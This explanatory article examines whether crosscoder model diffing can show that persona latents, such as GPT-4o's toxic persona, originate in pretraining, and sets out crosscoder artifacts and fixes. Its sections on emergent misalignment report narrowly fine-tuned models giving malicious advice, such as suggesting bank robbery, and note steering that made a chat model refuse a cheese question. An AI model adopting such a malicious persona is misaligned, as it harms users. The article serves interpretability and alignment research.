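# Can crosscoder model diffing show whether a persona latent comes from pretraining?

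## Persona latents and what it means to come from pretraining

A large language model can continue a text in the voice of a nurse, a forum troll, a film villain or a polite assistant. Researchers have found directions in these models' internal activations, called persona latents, that correspond to kinds of character. Strengthening one shifts the model's output towards that character. The best-known example is a "toxic persona" latent in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the model is trained on bad advice in a single subject, this latent becomes more active and the model begins to give malicious answers on other subjects too.

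Several research groups think that persona latents form during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that later stages mostly strengthen or weaken them. Model diffing offers a way to check this by comparing two versions of a model to see how training changed its internal representations. A crosscoder, one tool for model diffing, describes the activations of two models with a single list of concepts and sorts those concepts into shared and model-specific ones.

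Where a persona latent comes from affects where developers should intervene. If a harmful persona comes from pretraining text, they can filter that text or add to it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recommends adding good AI role models to training data for similar reasons. If post-training creates the persona, developers should change the data or rewards used at that stage.

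### How a chat model comes about

Pretraining is the first stage of building a chat model. Developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. To predict text well, the model needs some representation of people. For example, a story might have Linda ask David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, a model needs to track what both of them want. Marks and colleagues use the word persona for any character that a model learns to simulate in this way, whether a real person, a fictional one or an AI system.

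Many developers then add mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model trained on, describes it as an annealing stage in which developers continue training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while lowering the learning rate, to improve particular skills such as mathematics. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model through supervised training on example dialogues, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

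The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's open models had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. These three stages took about 47 days on the larger model, and post-training took about nine. A narrow fine-tune is smaller still, typically using a few thousand examples of one kind, such as bad medical advice, to train a finished chat model further.

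A base model can produce some form of the assistant character before any post-training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues prompted a model with fourteen sample conversations, each featuring a helpful assistant, and let it continue the pattern.

### Latents and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer computes an output from the list and adds it back. The list has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model that *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compares with its chat version. That model's state at one token and one layer is therefore a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. Much interpretability research starts from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this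 space.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a decoder direction, and each f(x) is a non-negative number giving the strength of one entry on the current token. Training favours close reconstruction and keeps all but a few f values at zero. A latent is an activation f together with its direction d. To learn what a latent stands for, researchers collect the passages on which f is highest and look for what they share. No one specifies the concepts in advance, and the latents depend on the training text and the sparsity rule as well as on the model. A crosscoder works the same way, but with one decoder direction per model for each latent.

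High activation on villains' speeches is only a correlation. Steering tests whether a latent influences behaviour. While the model runs, researchers replace x with x + αd at one layer, usually for every token, and observe how the output changes with the strength α. A negative α pushes the model away from the direction. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues (2024) on latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These latents activated strongly on passages where humans display the traits, and injecting them into an assistant's activations produced the same traits in its answers. A latent counts as a persona latent if it activates on a consistent kind of character and steering with it shifts the model's behaviour towards that character.

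Steering is imprecise. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), answers sometimes become incoherent or break off when steering is strong enough to produce misalignment. Adding a large vector can also change behaviour in ways that never occur when the model runs normally.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the interest in persona latents goes back to a 2025 finding that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions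 with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned on 44 test prompts, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0 to 40.7 percent.

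Marks and colleagues use character to explain the link between bad car advice and bank robbery, which have little in common as subjects. On their account, each training example is evidence about the sort of person who would give that answer to that question. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is probably not a competent and honest assistant, and may well be malicious. Fine-tuning on such code therefore makes the model give more weight to malicious characters, which it has been able to simulate since pretraining, and the malice then shows up when the model is asked about other subjects. This account fits well with a variation on the experiment in which the user in the training data explicitly asks for insecure code. The fine-tuned model then does not become broadly misaligned, although the code is essentially the same. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds a case in which the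 training text contains no assistant. After fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits can turn up in the assistant.

All of this evidence is behavioural, and a fine-tune that built a general disposition to harm from scratch might produce much the same answers. Wang and colleagues have an indirect argument against that possibility. Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment in their experiments, where the model received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. They suggest that such a limited signal may work by using a representation the model already has. The argument has some force, but the models had already been through post-training, so the representation may not come from pretraining.

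### Presence, meaning, effect and cause

The sentence "this latent comes from pretraining" can express four different claims, and evidence for one of them does not settle the others.

Presence is the claim that the latent's direction is in the base model. The direction has to account for more of the base model's activations than an arbitrary direction would, because every activation vector has some component along every direction.

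The claim about meaning is that the direction is active on the same content in the base model as in the chat model. Researchers can test this by running both models on the same text and comparing the tokens on which the latent is active.

Effect is the claim that steering the base model along the direction changes its behaviour in the same way as steering the chat model.

A persona latent comes from pretraining in the causal sense if it would not have formed, or would be weaker, without the relevant pretraining text. Comparing two finished models cannot establish this. Checkpoints saved during pretraining can show when the latent's direction appeared, and training a second model without that text would test the causal claim directly.

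Suppose a base model has a direction that is active whenever a villain speaks in a novel. During post-training, the chat model learns to use the same direction for its own voice when it replies to a user who tries to provoke it. The direction meets the presence criterion because it is in both models. It fails the meaning criterion on chat transcripts because the base model leaves it inactive where the chat model activates it. Steering gives a mixed result, since it makes the base model write nastier dialogue for its fictional characters but makes the chat model threaten the user in the first person. Pretraining on novels caused the direction to exist, but post-training caused the assistant to speak with it. A researcher who tested only presence would call this persona inherited, while one who compared activations on chat transcripts would call it new, even though both measured correctly.

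Real models show milder versions of the same split. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, but in the version that OpenAI fine-tuned for ChatGPT, it is most active on jailbreaks, prompts that ask the model to take on an abnormal character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracts a direction for the default assistant character from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then adds it to their base models. The direction's effect partly carried over, since the base models tended to complete openings such as "My job is to" as helpful kinds of human being. The paper concludes that the direction mainly inherits from human personas and acquires its association with being an AI in post-training.

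### Before the narrow fine-tune, or before post-training

Studies of emergent misalignment usually start from a chat model. If a persona latent already fires or steers behaviour in that model, the narrow fine-tune did not create it. But the latent may still come from post-training. Developers commonly train chat models on harmful requests and suitable refusals, and this training could conceivably create a representation of a badly behaved assistant.

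In the Llama-3.3-70B experiment, a direction for honesty was extracted from the chat model before the narrow fine-tune and added to the misaligned model afterwards. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7 to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the steering method. The score on MASK, a test of honesty, rose from 46.2 to 79.4 or 74.6 percent, above the original chat model's 56.3 percent. A usable honesty direction therefore existed before the narrow fine-tune and survived it. The experiment, like others of this design, doesn't show whether that direction existed before post-training.

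Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tunes on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which was post-trained on data without refusals and rewarded for answering every query. Fine-tuning on wrong advice misaligned it about as much as it misaligned the ordinary GPT-4o, so the effect does not require safety training. But the helpful-only model had still learned to speak as an assistant in post-training, so this result does not show that the persona latent comes from pretraining.

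Claims about what exists before post-training require measurements on the base model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on evaluation prompts from the pretrained and instruct models before any narrow fine-tuning. Either set of activations could predict fine-grained alignment scores after the fine-tuning. This result is correlational and doesn't identify a specific latent, but it suggests that part of what determines where misalignment will appear is already present before post-training.

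### Chat data inside base models

Even measuring a persona latent in the base model does not by itself show that it came from human writing, because a released base model's training data may already include conversations with AI assistants.

According to the Olmo 3 report, the mid-training mixture includes dialogues from Tülu 3, an earlier post-training dataset, at about 1.1 percent of the tokens, and Flan, a collection of tasks in the form of instructions, at about 5 percent. It also contains step-by-step reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Ettinger and colleagues included such data to prepare the model for post-training. In a trial on an intermediate mixture, adding instructions and reasoning traces raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7. Some of this text may well appear again in the long-context stage, since about two thirds of that stage's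 tokens come from the mid-training mixture. The released Olmo 3 Base model has gone through all these stages.

Ettinger and colleagues also removed the special markers that separate user turns from assistant turns, and joined the messages with double line breaks. In their tests, models trained with the markers kept emitting them, which disrupted the automatic scoring. The score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. Because the markers are gone, persona researchers who search the corpus for them would miss these dialogues.

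Olmo 3 follows common practice in including instruction data before post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) treats such data as a usual ingredient and cites findings that a share of about 1 percent considerably reduces the instruction tuning needed later. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* report (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token pretraining corpus that includes synthetic data in the style of supervised fine-tuning. Its new pretraining data also include multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, with reasoning from a Qwen model. Anyone tracing an assistant's moral character to human literature would first have to account for this material.

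Developers also differ on where pretraining ends. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) counts mid-training as post-training, so about 60 billion tokens, roughly 30 percent of them general chat, come after the base checkpoint. In Olmo 3, comparable data come before the base checkpoint. This difference alone could make a latent look chat-specific in one model family and inherited in another.

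Ordinary web text also contributes, since people write a lot about chatbots. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with those of its chat version step by step and asked the hybrids who had trained them. At early stages, the answer was ChatGPT by OpenAI. They presume that the chat layers represented the speaker as a chatbot and the base layers supplied the name that their training data made most likely.

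A persona latent in a recent base model might therefore come from novels, articles about AI, or transcripts of older assistants. Checkpoints from early in pretraining at least exclude the mid-training data, which makes *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) particularly valuable. It finds that directions for character traits extracted from early Olmo 3 checkpoints still steer the finished chat model.

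### Rival histories

A persona latent in a chat model could have arisen in four ways, and a researcher should find something different in the base model for each.

| History | Presence | Meaning | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formed in pretraining, then amplified | Yes | Same content | Same shift in behaviour | Pretraining data |
| Formed in pretraining, then given a new role | Yes | Overlaps in part | Related shift, perhaps in another voice | Pretraining data for the direction, post-training for the role |
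| Created in post-training | No | None | Little beyond general disturbance | Post-training data |
| Artifact of the dictionary | Open until tested directly | Open | Open | Open |

OpenAI favours amplification, though it is tentative about the source, saying that the model can represent a misaligned persona "presumably as a result of training on diverse internet text." *The Assistant Axis* fits better with a direction from pretraining that takes on a new role. The two histories are hard to tell apart by steering alone, because under both, the direction should have a recognisable effect in the base model.

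Marks and colleagues also consider the possibility that the assistant is "learned from scratch", with representations unrelated to those of any character in the pretraining corpus. They think the evidence is against this, partly because SAEs trained on base models typically work well on the chat models made from them. This is good evidence about most latents but weaker evidence about any particular one, since a dictionary can transfer well overall and still miss a few new concepts. Dumas and colleagues did find latents that appear specific to the chat model, several of them related to refusal.

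A dictionary can make an old concept look new or a new concept look old. The first crosscoder that Dumas and colleagues trained marked thousands of latents as chat-only, but most of these turned out to be present in both models. An SAE trained only on a base model's activations can make the opposite error. It has no latent for a concept that arises later, so it may represent a new persona as a combination of old ones.

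## How crosscoders sort latents and how the sparsity penalty misleads them

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from the base and chat models together, so a concept that exists only in the chat model can get its own entry. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they described as preliminary work. Within a year, another group found that the original training rule often makes concepts already in the base model look as if they exist only in the chat model.

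### One activation and two decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through the base model and the chat model and record the activations of both at one layer. Each token then has a pair of vectors, h_base and h_chat. From this pair the crosscoder computes a single activation for each latent:

f = max(0, e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + t)

The vectors e_base and e_chat determine what the latent responds to in each model, t is a constant, and taking the maximum keeps f from being negative. The crosscoder then rebuilds both vectors from the same set of activations, using a separate decoder direction for each model:

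ĥ_base = b_base + Σ f d_base

ĥ_chat = b_chat + Σ f d_chat

The sums run over all latents, and b_base and b_chat are constant vectors. Because both reconstructions use the same f, a latent that fires on a token fires equally strongly for both models. Any difference between the models has to appear in the lengths or directions of the decoder vectors.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over tokens:

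‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The last term is the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive on any given token, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the decoder lengths because training could otherwise reduce it to almost nothing by making every f tiny and every decoder long.

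Apart from the form of the penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end. Such an SAE would penalize the length of the joined decoder, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). Lindsey and colleagues note that this joint penalty gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents, and recommend it when model-specific latents don't matter. The crosscoder instead penalizes the sum of the two lengths, which puts much more pressure on the shorter decoder. If the chat decoder has length 1 and the base decoder has length 0.1, shortening the base decoder slightly reduces the sum about ten times as much as it reduces the joint length. The sum therefore tends to push a short decoder to zero, which makes model-specific latents stand out.

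Researchers then sort the latents by their relative norm difference:

½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The score is 0.5 when both decoders are equally long, 1 when the base decoder is zero and 0 when the chat decoder is zero. A common convention treats latents from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, those at 0.9 or above as chat-only and those at 0.1 or below as base-only. At a score of 0.9, the base decoder is a fifth as long as the chat decoder, so a latent labeled chat-only may still have a weak trace of its concept in the base model. The score also doesn't depend on direction, so a latent whose two decoders are equally long but point in different directions counts as shared.

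### First results on Claude and Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The relative decoder lengths formed three distinct clusters, which were shared, base-only and chat-only latents. Most latents were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model-specific latents to represent concepts the model learned or forgot during fine-tuning. If so, a persona latent in the chat-only cluster would come from post-training.

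Some of the base-only latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant that were at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, including dialogues with a smartphone assistant. This would make sense if post-training had replaced an older idea of what an assistant is. But Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples by hand and could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents.

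The two decoders pointed in almost the same direction for nearly all shared latents, but their alignment was very low or even negative for a few thousand. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way in these cases, but did not investigate them in depth. A persona that post-training had given a new role could be among them.

In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a general text collection, and half from chat logs. They found the same three clusters, with about 225 chat-specific latents and about 60 base-specific ones. They could not tell whether this imbalance came from Gemma or from their setup. They labelled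 the speakers in plain text because Gemma's official chat format often broke the base model, and this choice may have affected the imbalance.

Two of their examples show how hard such clusters are to interpret. One base-specific latent seemed to fire when an assistant starts to answer an instruction, and one chat-specific latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer. Post-training might have replaced the first representation with the second, or the crosscoder might have split a single concept into two.

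### Complete Shrinkage

*Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced many false chat-only latents to the L1 penalty. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. One of the two artifacts it describes is Complete Shrinkage, in which the penalty sets a latent's base decoder to zero even though the base model represents the concept.

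A made-up example with a single concept shows how this happens. Suppose the concept has strength a in a model's activations, and the crosscoder learns it at strength c, which is the latent's activation multiplied by its decoder length. For each model, training minimises

(a − c)² + λc

The first term is the error from learning the wrong strength, and the second is the penalty. The minimum is at c = a − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model is learned at 0.5. If the same concept has strength 0.4 in the base model, it is learned at 0. Leaving it out gives an error of 0.4² = 0.16, and learning it at any positive strength would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error.

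The relative norm difference is then 1, as it would be if the base model lacked the concept entirely, even though it has the concept at 40 percent of its chat strength. Even a small difference between the models can produce this score. With strengths of 0.6 in the chat model and 0.45 in the base model, the crosscoder would learn the concept at 0.1 and 0. The score is 1 whenever only the weaker strength falls below the cutoff of λ/2. Real crosscoders are much more complicated, but the penalty puts the same pressure on weak concepts.

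Persona latents are especially prone to this error. If a persona formed in pretraining and post-training amplified it, it is weaker in the base model. The L1 penalty can then remove it from the base side of the dictionary, making it look as though post-training created the persona.

### Latent Decoupling

In the other artifact, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models on the same token. A shared latent with an activation of 1 and two decoders of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activation of 1 and one decoder of length 1, have a penalty of 1 each, so their total is also 2. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 loss doesn't favor the shared latent. A penalty on the number of active latents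 would be twice as large for the two separate latents.

The split can even have an advantage when the two models use a concept on partly different text. Suppose a villain concept is active at strength 1 on 80 tokens in both models, on another 10 in the chat model only, and on another 10 in the base model only. An accurate dictionary would need a shared latent for the 80 tokens, plus a chat-only latent and a base-only latent for 10 tokens each. The total penalty would be 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180. With only a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each active on 90 tokens, the penalty is also 180, and the crosscoder uses one fewer latent. But on 80 of the chat-only latent's 90 tokens, the concept is active in the base model too.

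Minder and colleagues looked for such splits in a crosscoder they trained with the L1 penalty. They found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat decoder pointed in nearly the same direction as a base-only latent's base decoder (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, while in others they overlapped substantially. Minder and colleagues concluded that the models sometimes encode a concept in the same way but use it in different situations. The same pattern would appear if post-training had given an old persona a new role. Anyone who finds a chat-only persona latent should therefore check whether a base-only latent has almost the same direction.

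### Latent Scaling

Since the decoder lengths can be wrong, Minder and colleagues developed a test that goes back to the activations. Latent Scaling takes a latent's activations f and its chat decoder d_chat, and measures how well they account for a set of target vectors y, one for each token. It finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f d_chat − y‖²

where the sum runs over tokens. Expanding the square gives β²‖d_chat‖² Σ f² − 2β Σ f (d_chat · y), plus a term that does not depend on β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

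β = Σ f (d_chat · y) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ f²)

This is an ordinary least-squares fit. β is large if the targets have a large component along the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent fires. Researchers compute β once with base-model targets and once with chat-model targets, then divide the first value by the second. A ratio near 0 indicates that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that both models represent it equally.

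In the shrinkage example, the concept has strength 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The ratio is 0.4 for any learned decoder length, because the length cancels out. So Latent Scaling detects the concept's weak presence in the base model, which the relative norm difference misses.

In the simple case where a concept is either present at a fixed strength or absent, β equals that strength multiplied by the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the target contains the concept. A persona present in the base model at 40 percent strength on all of these tokens therefore gets the same ratio, 0.4, as one present at full strength on 40 percent of them. The first would fit amplification and the second a change of role. Researchers have to compare the activations token by token to tell these cases apart.

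Minder and colleagues use two versions of the ratio, one for each artifact. The error ratio's target is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If the penalty has wrongly set the base decoder to zero, the concept is still in this remainder and the error ratio is high. The reconstruction ratio's target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. If a separate base-only latent represents the concept, the base reconstruction contains the concept and the reconstruction ratio is high. A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

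The made-up examples give these scores, assuming that no other latents interfere:

| Latent | Relative norm difference | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Chat-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept at strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | No |
| Villain concept split into two latents | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | No |
| Concept absent from the base model | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

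The chat-only latent fires on 90 tokens, and the base model also represents the concept on 80 of them, which gives the ratio of 0.89. Both ratios are needed because each false latent passes one test and fails the other.

A chat-specific latent would pass both tests even if the base model represented its concept at 15 percent of its strength in the chat model. Even ratios of zero apply only to the inputs on which the latent fires, so a chat-specific latent may still be a concept from pretraining that the chat model uses on new inputs.

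### BatchTopK

Latent Scaling finds false latents after training. Minder and colleagues also changed the training, replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that Bussmann and colleagues proposed for SAEs in 2024. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder computes f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for every latent on every token. It keeps the activations with the n × k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, tokens have 100 active latents on average. The loss consists of the reconstruction errors and a small extra term that reactivates unused latents. After training, the crosscoder uses a fixed threshold instead of comparing values within the batch.

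This removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. The loss no longer penalizes decoder norm, so the base decoder can grow until it fits the base activations as well as possible. In the earlier example, the crosscoder would learn a decoder norm of 1 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model. The relative norm difference would be 0.8, so the latent would not be classified as chat-only.

It also discourages Latent Decoupling. In the villain example, the accurate three-latent solution uses 100 activations, one on each of the 100 tokens. The two-latent solution uses 180, because both latents are active on the 80 tokens the models share. The total number of activations is limited, so the extra 80 can't be used to represent anything else. The accurate solution does need one more dictionary entry, so Latent Decoupling could still be favored if the dictionary is too small.

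BatchTopK has a different bias, which favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, the crosscoder will select a shared latent that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a latent that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. They tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but Latent Decoupling also increased, and there was no gain in chat-specific latents.

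Dumas and colleagues point out that, because of this bias, a crosscoder learns a model-specific latent only if it is unusually useful. Those latents therefore tend to fire often, and the crosscoder may miss subtler differences. A harmful persona that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation could easily be among the differences it misses, so the lack of a chat-only latent for that persona in a BatchTopK crosscoder is only weak evidence that it was already in the base model.

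### Chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on activations from layer 13 (of 26) in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents and was trained on a mixture of web text and chat logs. The BatchTopK crosscoder averaged 100 active latents per token. The L1 crosscoder averaged about 112 active latents after its first pass through the training data, and fewer after a second pass with a slightly stronger sparsity penalty. On held-out text, the finished L1 crosscoder explained about 84 percent of the variance in the activations, and the BatchTopK crosscoder about 88 percent.

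Sorted by relative norm difference, the L1 crosscoder's latents included 3,176 chat-only, 1,437 base-only and 53,569 shared ones. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only and 5 base-only latents, with 62,373 shared.

Latent Scaling contradicted most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only labels. The ratio was above 0.6 for 2,132 of the 3,176 latents (67 percent), and Minder and colleagues counted those labels as clearly false. Only one of the 134 BatchTopK latents was above 0.6. The thresholds for a chat-specific latent are stricter. The ranks that Minder and colleagues list for individual latents give an estimate of how many pass. An L1 latent with an error ratio of 0.197 ranks 404th in its group, so only about 400 of the 3,176 can meet the error threshold, and some of those fail the reconstruction threshold. By the same reasoning, at least 125 of the 134 BatchTopK latents pass both.

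BatchTopK shortened the list but also found more latents that are specific to the chat model. At a cutoff of 0.2 on the ratios, it had 301 such latents and L1 had 13. At 0.4, it had 979 and L1 had 201. The 301 latents must include many outside the chat-only group of 134, so the usual cutoff of 0.9 on the relative norm difference leaves out some good candidates. Still, the relative norm difference agreed closely with Latent Scaling in the BatchTopK crosscoder, with correlations of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio.

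In the L1 crosscoder, the agreement was poor. One latent responds strongly to questions about Gemma itself and to requests for the model's personal opinions. Its error ratio of 0.055 and reconstruction ratio of 0.276 easily qualify it as chat-specific, but it ranks only 2,686th of the 3,176 chat-only latents by relative norm difference. A researcher working down that list would have to check thousands of latents, most of them wrongly labeled chat-only, before reaching it.

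Signs of Latent Decoupling also disappeared in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where no chat-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction as a latent with a relative norm difference below 0.6. However, only 61 percent of its shared latents had base and chat decoders with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with about 90 percent for the L1 crosscoder. A shared label from BatchTopK therefore shows that both models use the latent, but its direction may differ between them. To support the claim that a persona's direction is present in the base model, a researcher should compare the directions of the latent's two decoders as well as their lengths.

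The chat-only latents from BatchTopK were also easier to interpret. One fires when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Others fire on jokes, requests for a summary, or questions the model lacks the information to answer. Steering with two of the refusal latents changed how the chat model responded to "How do I make cheese?" A latent for harmful requests made it refuse, citing the complexity of the process and the safety precautions required. A latent for stereotypes made it warn about harmful generalisations. The model still went on to discuss cheese in both cases.

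None of the fifteen latents that Minder and colleagues list for this crosscoder clearly represents a kind of character. The closest is one for questions about personal experiences and feelings. Its activation reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" It may well be part of how the chat model represents itself as something a user can ask about, but it responds to a type of question, not a type of speaker. These results are therefore better evidence about how far to trust a chat-only label than about where any particular persona comes from.

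### Other models and kinds of training

Minder and colleagues also found false labels in the L1 crosscoder released by Kissane and colleagues, which has 265 chat-only latents at the 0.9 cutoff. When they applied Latent Scaling to it, many of these latents showed Complete Shrinkage or Latent Decoupling, and the error ratios were even higher than in their own, larger crosscoder. A smaller group of the chat-only latents did behave differently from the shared latents.

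They also trained new pairs of crosscoders on other models. Two comparisons were between base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 models. Another was between a chat version of Gemma and Meditron, a version fine-tuned on medical data. The last was between a small DeepSeek reasoning model and Nemotron, which NVIDIA made from it by further reinforcement learning. In the table, a latent counts as new if its relative norm difference is at least 0.9, and as false if its Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6.

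| Later model | Change from the earlier model | New latents, L1 | False, L1 | New latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | Post-training | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | Post-training | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | Post-training | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron | Medical fine-tuning | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
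| Nemotron | Reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoder is least reliable when the two models are very similar. When it compares a model before and after medical fine-tuning or further reinforcement learning, nearly all the latents it labels as new were already in the earlier model. This is a serious problem for research on emergent misalignment, which usually compares a chat model with a narrow fine-tune of it.

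The zeros for BatchTopK are harder to interpret. Further training may have mostly adjusted existing concepts in these two models, or the crosscoder may have missed what was new. Looser Latent Scaling cutoffs give some support to the second possibility. At a cutoff of 0.4, BatchTopK had 55 latents for Meditron and 2 for Nemotron, though none reached a relative norm difference of 0.9. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders identified at most five of ten known narrow fine-tunes.

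*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) later used BatchTopK to compare models from different families. A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread instead applies a lighter sparsity penalty to a small set of latents designated as shared.

### How much of the difference the latents capture

A latent can be specific to the chat model without having much influence on its answers. To measure that influence, Minder and colleagues built hybrids of the two Gemma models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the hybrid's next-token predictions with those of the real chat model.

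The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. With no latents added, the divergence averaged 0.282 over full responses and 1.047 over the second through tenth tokens. So the models differ most at the start of an answer, which typically settles whether a chat model will help, refuse or ask for more information.

Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59 percent over full responses and by 78 percent over those nine tokens. The figures were almost the same for L1 and BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder therefore captures about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK crosscoder, and its weakness is in how it divides that difference among latents.

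To test the sorting, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only latents from L1 and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, then split each set in half by relative norm difference. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the nine early tokens by 50 percent and the bottom half by only 6 percent. For L1, the bottom half did better, leaving a divergence of 0.619 compared with 0.740 for the top half. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. Two different methods thus agree on which latents matter, which is good evidence that Latent Scaling measures a real property of the models.

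The effect was smaller over full responses. The top half of the BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence by about 18 percent, from 0.282 to 0.230, and the bottom half reduced it by about 5 percent. Much of what distinguishes the chat model later in an answer must lie outside the latents that look most chat-specific.

Some of the difference between the chat and base models lies outside the dictionary. Minder and colleagues also built a hybrid from the base model's reconstruction and the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activations that no latent accounts for. Over full responses, this hybrid came slightly closer to the chat model than the one with all the latents. Dumas and colleagues put the reduction in divergence from the chat model at about 60 percent for each hybrid. The two figures total more than 100 percent because the effects of separate changes to the activations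 don't simply add up. Over the nine early tokens, the hybrid with the BatchTopK error reduced the divergence by only 45 percent, compared with 78 percent for the one with the latents.

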